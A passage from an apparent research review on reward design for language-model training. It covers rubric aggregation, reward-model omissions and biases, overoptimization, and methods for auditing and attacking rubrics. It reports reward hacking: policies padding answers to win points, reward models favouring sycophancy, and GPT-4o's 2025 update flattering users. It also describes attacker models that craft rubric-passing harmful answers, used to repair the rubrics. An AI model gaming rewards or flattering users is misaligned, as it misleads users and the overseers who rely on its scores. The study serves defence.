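u₂ = (v₂ − ρ·v₁) / √(1 − ρ²)

After whitening, the scores for communication style and factual reliability both clearly declined, but a whitened score can fall even when the quality itself has not. If ρ is 0.6 and v₁ rises by one standard deviation while v₂ stays the same, u₂ falls by 0.75. The curve shows that communication style did not keep pace with the other dimensions, and its shape could change if the dimensions were ordered differently.

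The conciseness criteria are the clearest case of criteria that others outweigh. They carry about a third of the weight in communication style, but answers met them less and less often as the total score rose. The judge deducted points for long-windedness, but the policy gained more on other criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant material.

### Equal weight for each dimension

Xia and colleagues compare answers separately within each dimension to give dimensions with few criteria more influence. Their method, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation (FRDA), applies GRPO's advantage formula to the scores in each dimension, averages the resulting advantages over the dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers, and normalizes the result once more.

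Suppose a rubric gives 9 points for content and 1 for conciseness. Answer A earns 80% of the content points, B earns all of them, and C earns 85%. Only A and C earn the conciseness point. The table shows the final advantage of each answer under three rules.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Plain average of the two dimensions | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.27 | +0.64 | −1.13 |
| B | +1.17 | −1.41 | −0.17 |
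| C | +0.10 | +0.77 | +1.30 |

The weighted sum favors the long-winded B. The plain average penalizes B heavily, because the score for a dimension with a single yes-or-no criterion is either 0 or 1, while the content scores differ by only 0.2. FRDA puts the two dimensions on the same scale and favors C, which is concise and has slightly better content than A.

Xia and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps in three subjects and averaged its test scores over steps 400 to 600. They also tested a method that randomly drops half the criteria when calculating the reward.

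| Benchmark | Untrained | Weighted sum | Random dropping | FRDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

The gain was smallest in medicine, where the weight was already spread most evenly across the dimensions. The total rubric score rose at nearly the same rate with FRDA as with the weighted sum, so FRDA had not simply slowed training. In chat, FRDA's answers were shorter at step 600 (4,496 against 5,180) and met the conciseness criteria more often. The table gives one result per method and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated runs, so small differences mean little.

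A plain average of the dimensions scored 64.8 on Arena-Hard, below the original weighted sum's 67.4. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally why equal weights don't produce equal influence. For judges that give continuous scores, it defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gain, so a criterion counts for less than its weight suggests when the judge scores the two groups similarly.

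When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, the share of groups that their judge, Mistral-7B, ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies the judge's random errors on it. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%, and a model trained on the limited scores did better on a writing benchmark than one trained on the raw scores.

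FRDA has a similar weakness because it divides by the spread within each dimension. Suppose eight answers are all concise, the rubric has one criterion for conciseness, and the judge wrongly fails one of them. That answer gets −2.65 for the dimension, and each of the others gets +0.38. In a weighted sum where conciseness holds a tenth of the weight, the same mistake would lower that answer's score by only 0.1 out of 1.

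### What aggregation leaves unexplained

The two accounts differ in whether the worse answer lost any points for its fault. The long-winded chat answers lost points on conciseness but still won because their other points outweighed the loss. If an answer meets every criterion but leaves the emergency referral until the end, and no criterion forbids that, it scores 1.0 under both a weighted sum and ProRubric's formula. Regrouping the criteria can't penalize a fault that none of them mentions. Lv and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their prerequisites.

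Aggregation can still affect how much harm an omission does, because it helps determine which answers score highest. If a weighted sum adds points for every extra item, crowded answers score highest, and clarity, which the rubric omits, suffers. Grouping gives less credit for isolated items, so it weakens the link between crowding and high scores, but the rubric still has no criterion for clarity. This would explain why grouping recovered some of the lost appropriateness but left most of the loss.

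Adding a criterion improved appropriateness about as much as grouping the criteria did. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the weighted sum but added one fixed criterion on directness, scope and suitability, which raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2. Grouping alone reached 34.9, and ProRubric with the same extra criterion reached 43.1. The improvement under an unchanged weighted sum suggests that aggregation was not the whole problem.

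ProRubric's gains also come partly from new content. Its failure clauses can forbid needless high-risk tests or making a decision hard to find, which the original criteria did not. These clauses contributed little in medicine, where removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, less than the difference between the three ProRubric runs. In science, where grouping the original criteria achieved little, the rewritten descriptions mattered more.

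The chat study has its own gaps, because each prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions. Some omissions are harmless, since many questions raise no safety issue. But FRDA averages only over the dimensions present, so it can't reward conciseness on a prompt whose rubric doesn't mention style. Xia and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and use a preference model to fill the gaps.

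The evidence therefore supports the view that aggregation is a second cause, alongside omission. In the medical experiments, changes to grouping and scoring recovered between a third and a half of the lost appropriateness, though some of that recovery may reflect better judging. The rest of the loss is unexplained, and missing criteria are a plausible cause of much of it.

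## What learned reward models leave out

Anyone can read a rubric and look for missing criteria, but a reward model learns from people's choices and has no such list to check. Its scores can therefore leave out an attribute even though nobody decided to omit it.

### How a criterion drops out of preference data

Suppose raters compare two answers to the fever question that differ only in the painkiller dosage, which is correct in one and false in the other. Few raters will look it up. If 4% do so and always choose correctly, and the rest pick at random, the correct answer wins 52% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that win rate into a score difference of

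ln(0.52 / 0.48) = 0.08

An extra paragraph of reassurance that wins 60% of its comparisons adds ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 to the reward, about five times what a false dosage subtracts. The reward model barely penalizes the false dosage even though it has learned the raters' choices accurately, so hiring more raters of the same kind would not help.

A criterion can also drop out if the compared answers never differ on it. Suppose the score is a · (warning signs listed) + b · (dosage correct). If both answers in every pair give a correct dosage, b cancels when the formula subtracts one score from the other, so any value of b, even a negative one, fits the choices equally well.

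The final value of b then depends on something other than the preferences, such as the language model the developers built the reward model from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, open models from Meta and Google. They used each reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" For the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned relationships, such as "Love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For the Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned achievement or freedom. The two families differed even when their preference data and training procedure were the same. Little else can affect the score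 of a one-word reply, so the effect on a full medical answer could be smaller.

Finally, a reward model can learn a feature that accompanies the criterion in the training data instead of the criterion itself. Suppose that in every training pair the answer with the correct dosage is also the longer one. Three reward models would predict the same choices: one that gives 2 points for correctness, one that gives 2 points for length, and one that gives 1 point for each. For a long answer with a false dosage, they would give 0, 2 and 1 points, respectively. The training pairs contain no such answer, but a policy trained to maximize reward may well write one.

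### High test accuracy and poor behavior

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) describes these problems with a causal graph. Some features cause the true reward. Nuisance features have no effect on it but correlate with the causal ones, perhaps because of how the data was collected. In a second version of the graph, the true reward also depends on features that the reward model cannot observe. The paper uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward predicts held-out preferences well, but a policy optimized for it does badly on the true reward.

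The researchers tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They generated the preferences from a programmed reward, so they knew the true reward exactly. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success after training on it | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
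| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in most of the training examples. The reward model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a lower absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

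The test set did not reveal the problem because its examples resembled the training examples, whereas the optimized robot moved into situations that neither set contained. Accuracy is also an average, so it can hide errors on a small share of cases. If 2% of test pairs depend on a correct dosage and a reward model guesses on all of them, its accuracy falls by only one percentage point. In the experiments with noisy preferences, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behavior than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

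Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task to test the effect of an unobserved feature. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, which shows that the policy did not need to see the food. A similar problem arises with text when raters run the code in two answers to choose the one that works, but the reward model only reads the code.

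These reward models were small networks with two hidden layers, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often a large language model would fail. The causes are more general because they lie in the data and in the inputs the reward model receives.

### The overoptimization curve

No program can compute the true reward for a language model's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by replacing the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

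They used two kinds of optimization. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the gain erodes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, but the gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. These points correspond to 4 and 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

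Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6. Its predictions held when they tested it with n up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from optimization but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

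Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is then

gain in proxy × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

When quality and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, and quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality. They compare this to the omitted attributes analyzed by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. This is an interpretation, since the experiments did not identify which attributes the proxy reward models had missed.

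The main limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that the gold model only stands in for what people want. The curve measures only what the proxy loses relative to the gold model. If the raters whose choices shaped the gold model overlooked false dosages, the gold model probably does too, and an answer with a false dosage would count as good on the curve.

Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not stop the overoptimization.

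Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

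√min(log M, K)

The logarithm arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. In the theoretical model, answer quality follows a normal distribution, and the expected best of N normal draws grows only about as fast as √(2 log N). The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments. It implies that developers should let the policy's distance from its starting point grow only in proportion to log M. When data is the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 11%.

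That is a modest gain, and it holds only if the labels reflect the true reward apart from random noise. If raters cannot see an attribute, extra comparisons only make the reward model fit the wrong target more closely.

### Biases in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy benchmark, and the fifth was an older DeBERTa-based model.

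The test for length bias used school math problems with three generated answers to each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded correct one averaging 477. A reward model that scores answers on correctness should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. The DeBERTa model was near chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but did much better when the correct one was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

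To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five reward models scored incorrect answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain even when it is likely to be wrong.

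In the sycophancy test, the user's message suggested an answer. The test included only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so any change was due to the suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
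| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Skywork-Llama-8B led RewardBench 2 at the time, but it scored answers that agreed with the user's mistake above correct ones on almost a third of the questions whose answers it otherwise ranked correctly.

A bonus for length or agreement is technically a wrong target rather than an omission, but the two are hard to separate in a learned reward because the irrelevant feature may be there in place of the relevant one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers about why leaves change color. One is long and well formatted but includes a made-up "autumn hormone", and the other is plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scores the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468 for the correct one. Truth may be missing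 from the score, or formatting may have outweighed it.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of five reward models to make their scores depend less on attributes such as length and confidence. On pairs where human preference conflicted with style, the original models chose the answer people preferred 33% of the time on average. The edit raised this to 51%, which is about chance. So once style had less influence, the scores contained little information about people's preferences on these pairs. However, the pairs were chosen to be difficult, and the edit may also have removed some useful information.

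Fein and colleagues got a similar result by removing the direction in the network's internal state that corresponded to length. On math problems, the average correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the best of 64 answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The correlation was small to begin with, so there was little to gain. The same technique reduced the biases about hedging and answer position. It did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions had side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

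Benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to how useful a reward model will be in training. Shinoda and colleagues used each of two reward models to label preference data for the same Llama model. One, with 70 billion parameters, scored 96.6% on the original RewardBench, and the other, FsfairX, scored 86.7%. The resulting policies won 49.6% and 49.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, respectively, or 40.6% and 37.8% after a correction for length.

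### Audits by editing answers and inspecting data

The natural way to learn what a reward model responds to is to change one thing in an answer and score it again. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A language model, the explainer, reads two answers with different scores and proposes behaviors that might explain the gap, such as putting the warning signs in a list. An editing step adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. He and colleagues then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass.

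GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time across three reward models, and those from the best trained explainers passed 41% to 48% of the time. Someone who reads a few high-scoring answers and guesses why they scored well is therefore likely to be wrong, even if the guess sounds right.

RewardExplainer finds what a reward model rewards by starting from a gap in scores and looking for the cause. An attribute that has no effect on the score never passes its tests, so a person has to think of the attribute and make an edit that should change the score. For example, one could change the dosage from 400 milligrams to 4,000 and see whether the score drops. If it doesn't, the reward model doesn't account for the dosage.

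Bhalla and colleagues inspect the preference data before anyone trains on it. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. Statistical tests then identify the features that are more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, which gives a list of things a model may learn from the data.

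They applied this to Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset, and found signs that it teaches models several unintended lessons. After preference training on it, models were more sycophantic and easier to talk into harmful answers. Besides subtracting an unwanted concept from the reward, developers can filter out the examples that teach it, or add a prompt during training that explicitly asks for the unwanted behavior. The model then associates the behavior with the prompt, which developers remove after training.

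Bhalla and colleagues tested these remedies by planting traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data for a Llama model, so they already knew what to remove. The remedies substantially reduced the traits, although filtering individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole answer.

A reader can also check the list of features for omissions. If a medical dataset produced features for warmth, length and disclaimers but none for accuracy, that would be a reason to worry. It would not be conclusive, because the autoencoder may have no feature for accuracy.

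### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

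OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

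Changing the weights on reward signals can change which answer scores higher, even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.56. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. The order changes when the ratings' weight passes one third.

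The case involves both an omission and a fault in how the signals were combined. A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer at that moment, but not whether the advice was good for them a month later, which the user can't yet know. The primary signal had made up for that omission until its influence shrank.

OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. The standard offline evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But such trials relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measures have much the same gap as the new reward signal, so the behavior that the signal had encouraged was likely to score well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers, released the update, and later called this the wrong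 decision.

OpenAI calls its account of the causes an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or the results of training without the new signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings. The gap in testing is better established because it does not depend on which change caused the sycophancy.

### Written and learned omissions

A person reading the fever rubric's three criteria can quickly see that none mentions dosages. Finding the same gap in a reward model requires suspecting it, changing the dosages in many answers and comparing the scores. The result applies only to the kinds of questions tested, because a model might penalize a false dosage for a common painkiller but not for a rare drug.

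A reward model can also capture qualities that nobody thought to write down. A parent who receives 10,000 characters in reply to "My baby has a fever" will probably prefer a shorter answer, and the model can learn something about length from that choice without a written criterion. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimizing against proxy reward models trained only on comparisons raised the gold score substantially before it fell.

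Some qualities are nevertheless hard to learn from comparisons. In the itch-scratching task, Tien and colleagues gave the reward model more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and every relevant measurement, and the robot still failed. Performance improved dramatically when they added one input, much like a written criterion, that indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

An omission is also easier to repair in a rubric, where the writer can add one line about dosages and leave the other criteria alone. For a reward model, developers need new comparisons in which the dosage varies and the labels reflect it. They could adapt the method that He and colleagues use against biases, which keeps the preferred answer, inserts a known flaw into the rejected one, and trains the reward model further on such pairs. Because this training changes the network that computes the whole score,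 the developers then have to check that the score still reflects the other qualities it did before.

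## Testing a reward for gaps before training

Developers can repair a gap in a reward only once they know about it, and finding it through a training run is expensive. Some checks need only a judge and a few sample answers. The most direct check, which also works on reward models, is to change one thing in an answer and score it again.

### What each edit earns

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried this on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, editing them to imitate what trained policies do. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under the weighted sum and three other rules.

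| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
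| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing, shown in the last row, keeps the meaning and so should not change the score, but it adds about one point. Changes of that size elsewhere in the table therefore mean little. Naming an item adds 7.3 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 8.7, which is well above that level.

The next step is to decide how each edit should change the reward. Adding a bare name should not raise it, while adding a needless high-risk test or dropping the key advice should lower it a good deal. The weighted sum gets all three wrong. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains 7.3 − 0.9 = 6.4 points, so GRPO would favor it over the original.

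The rows show different faults. The needless test loses no points because the rubrics have no criterion against it. Credit for a bare name more likely comes from loose wording or a lenient judge. The result for the deleted advice is harder to interpret. These rubrics have about 30 criteria, so an average one is worth about 3.3 points, and deleting the key advice lowered the score by less than a third of that. Perhaps the answer repeated the advice elsewhere, or had never earned points for it. The edit itself may also have been too mild, since it lowered the score only slightly under all four rules.

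In the column for one overall score, where the judge applied the original checklist as a whole, the needless test lowered the score by 4.5 points even though no criterion forbade it. A judge with that much freedom seems to apply its own standards for a good answer, which can leave the reward with fewer gaps than the rubric.

The same edits can test a new criterion before anyone trains on it. One test used the fixed criterion on directness, scope and suitability that later improved the medical policies. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's unedited answers on this criterion. The failure rate rose to 81.7% when the edit added terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1% when it deleted the key sentence, about the same as after a paraphrase (56.3%). So the criterion discourages padding but barely detects missing advice. A second judge reviewed a sample of the failures among answers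 with added detail and found 67.3% of them unwarranted.

Even when a reward favors a behavior, training may not produce it. The study also took answers to 300 training prompts in each of four subjects and either named an item, as before, or added correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for. It then checked how often the answers still passed a separate criterion against unhelpful or repeated material.

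| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding correct but unrequested material | Change in pass rate after adding that material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −25.0 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −33.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −31.9 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | −37.5 |

In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged for 195 of the 300 answers, because the criteria require things like a derivation. Writing was the only subject that improved in training, although the last two columns suggested it would do very badly. The edits show what the reward gives credit for, but not how a policy will get that credit or whether the result will read badly.

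They also cover only the faults that somebody thought to introduce. No one who had overlooked dosages would think of changing a dosage.

### Four searches for a missing criterion

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, automate the search for omissions. A language model first writes five draft rubrics for a prompt. To choose among them, the method compares sample answers from a strong model and a weak one, and computes for each criterion

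edge = share of strong answers that pass − share of weak answers that pass

The draft with the highest average edge wins. Four searches then add to it in turn. The fever rubric, which has no criterion on dosages, makes it easiest to see what each search can find.

- The first search looks through the four rejected drafts for criteria that the chosen one lacks. It finds the dosage criterion only if another draft happened to include it.
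- The second breaks the prompt into separate requirements and checks whether the rubric covers each one. A parent who asks what to do about a fever doesn't mention dosages, so this search probably finds nothing.
- For the third, a model writes deliberately bad answers. A reviewer sees the prompt and one such answer, but not the rubric, and lists its defects. If the bad answer contains a false dosage and the reviewer spots it, the defect becomes a criterion.
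- In the fourth, a model writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion in the rubric. A reviewer, again without the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need. It might ask for the maximum daily dose.

The last search targets missing information, not errors or excess, so it will tend to add presence criteria, which medical rubrics already have many of.

A pruning step removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any criterion that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. The cycle then runs a second time.

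To see whether the additions helped, Tkachenko and colleagues took eight new answers per task, each from a different model. They ranked the answers by the generated rubric and by one that human experts had written, then measured the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages over four benchmarks for the first cycle.

| After this step | Rank correlation | Criteria per rubric |
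|---|---|---|
| Choosing a draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Rejected drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Requirements in the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Deliberately bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Answers written to satisfy the rubric | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The first two searches added four criteria but did not improve agreement. Most of the gain came once the method had a concrete bad answer to work from. The order of the searches may have affected this result, since each one works on whatever the previous ones left. A difference as small as 0.007 could also be chance.

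The second cycle raised the correlation to 0.428, against 0.393 for the best competing method, but this is still not close agreement. For eight answers without ties, it means that an answer's two ranks typically differ by about 2.4 places, compared with 3.2 for unrelated rankings. On a fifth benchmark, which uses human preferences between pairs of answers, the method agreed with people 59.8% of the time and the closest competing method 59.3%, a difference smaller than the standard errors of nearly two points.

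Agreement with experts is also an imperfect test of completeness. If the experts forgot about dosages too, the correlation won't suffer.

In the training experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with these rubrics and once with those of the best competing method. On 500 held-out prompts, graded on the physicians' criteria, the model trained with these rubrics scored 0.0315 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043), a relative gain of 4.5%. Two other judges also scored it higher. But the experiment compared two complete methods, so it doesn't show how much the four searches contributed. And the test measured rubric coverage, which rose in the medical experiments even as the advice got worse, and nobody compared the answers without a rubric.

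Relying on the edge can remove a useful criterion when the strong model has a bad habit. Suppose the strong model writes longer answers, and 40% of them pass a criterion against unneeded material, compared with 60% of the weak model's answers. The edge is −0.20, so the method discards the criterion. The method assumes that the strong model's habits are good, but rubric training encourages wordiness.

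### Attacking the rubric

The third and fourth searches look for bad answers and for high-scoring answers separately. The search that Yang and colleagues describe in *Rubric Armor* wants both in one answer. An attacker model reads the task and the current rubric, then writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion and still fail the user, with a description of the defect. The attack succeeds if

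- a judge passes the answer on every criterion, and
- a quality judge, which never sees the rubric, confirms that the defect is real and does substantial harm.

Another model then makes the smallest revision that would catch the defect. The judge scores the answer again, and the revision is kept only if the answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

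A successful attack on the fever rubric would be easy to write. An answer could name the likely cause, list the warning signs, give home care advice, and recommend ten times the correct painkiller dose. The repaired rubric adds a fourth criterion, that any dosage be correct. With the method's equal weights, this lowers the answer's score from 1.0 to 0.75.

Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gives the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Random guessing would score 50%.

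| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written directly from the prompt | 70.1% |
| Revised after a model described possible defects, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Revised using an answer that satisfies the rubric, with no deliberate defect | 72.8% |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1% |

Ordinary self-criticism, shown in the second row, helps little, and it lowered accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons from 74.7% to 69.1%. A model asked what might be wrong with its rubric will name a defect even when there is none, and criteria based on imaginary defects can penalize good answers. The other models have a written answer to check.

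The rubrics hardly grew during repair. On one group of tests, the average rubric went from 4.4 criteria to 4.7, while accuracy rose by more than 11 points. Most repairs therefore seem to have tightened or replaced existing criteria, so the method may do more to fix loose wording than to add missing criteria.

Rubrics repaired by the full method also mostly produced better policies in training on 2,000 real user prompts, coming first in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, the margin was small on a general benchmark. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 40.0% before training to 42.4% with the repaired rubrics and 41.7% with directly written ones. The margin was larger on the hard subset of HealthBench, where its accuracy score rose from 31.8 to 35.0 with the repaired rubrics and 32.3 with the direct ones.

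An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the rubric is sound. The attacker may not have thought of an exploit that exists, and a rubric with 30 criteria can resist attack simply because full marks are harder to earn on a longer rubric. Training can still favor a bad answer that falls short of full marks if it outscores a better one. In the rubric with ten one-point criteria, the answer that never mentions emergency care scores 0.8 and beats a safer one at 0.6. The attack test would not count that answer because it fails two criteria.

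### Sound criteria, incomplete rubric

Experts who review a rubric usually ask whether each listed criterion belongs there. This catches bad criteria but is nearly useless for finding missing ones, because the average rating can stay the same or even rise when criteria are removed. Suppose a complete fever rubric has four criteria, and a panel of five votes on which are essential. "Names the likely cause" and "any dosage is correct" get five votes each, for a content validity ratio of 1. The other two get four votes each, for a ratio of 0.6. The average is 0.8. If the dosage criterion and one of the weaker ones are deleted, the average is still 0.8. If only the two weaker ones are deleted, it rises to 1.

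Aich and colleagues confirmed this by deliberately damaging 60 expert rubrics. They made eight faulty versions of each, with a different kind of fault in half of the criteria. The simulated panel's average rating held up when they deleted half of the criteria, but collapsed when they made the criteria easy to game. A developer couldn't detect the deletion from the number of criteria either, because someone who receives a rubric with eight criteria can't tell that it once had sixteen.

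A statistical classifier identified the kind of fault in 75.0% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It used the changes in 17 measurements between the damaged rubric and its clean original. That's a fair way to study the measurements, but a developer with an incomplete rubric has no complete original for comparison. Aich and colleagues say that diagnosis outside the experiment would need norms from a large population of rubrics.

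Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and one rubric, named the right fault, or correctly reported none, in 56.7% of cases. It judged only 18% of the undamaged rubrics to be free of faults. This is a reason for caution about any model's claim that a rubric has gaps, including the omissions that five models flagged in HealthBench Professional. However, some of the faults that Opus reported in the undamaged rubrics may have been real.

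A better check begins with the task. In another of the measurements, five simulated experts propose objectives from the instructions alone, and a combined list assigns each objective a weight. The measurement then compares those weights with the share of the rubric that serves each objective:

representativeness = 1 − JSD(intended weights, actual shares)

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Say the experts want 40% of the fever rubric on warning signs, 30% on safe dosages and 30% on home care, while the actual shares are 50%, 0% and 50%. The score, 1 − JSD, is then 0.83. This is high for a rubric that omits a vital objective, so it helps to check the shares as well as the score. If the experts also overlook dosages, the intended weights become 57% for warning signs and 43% for home care, and the same rubric scores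 0.996.

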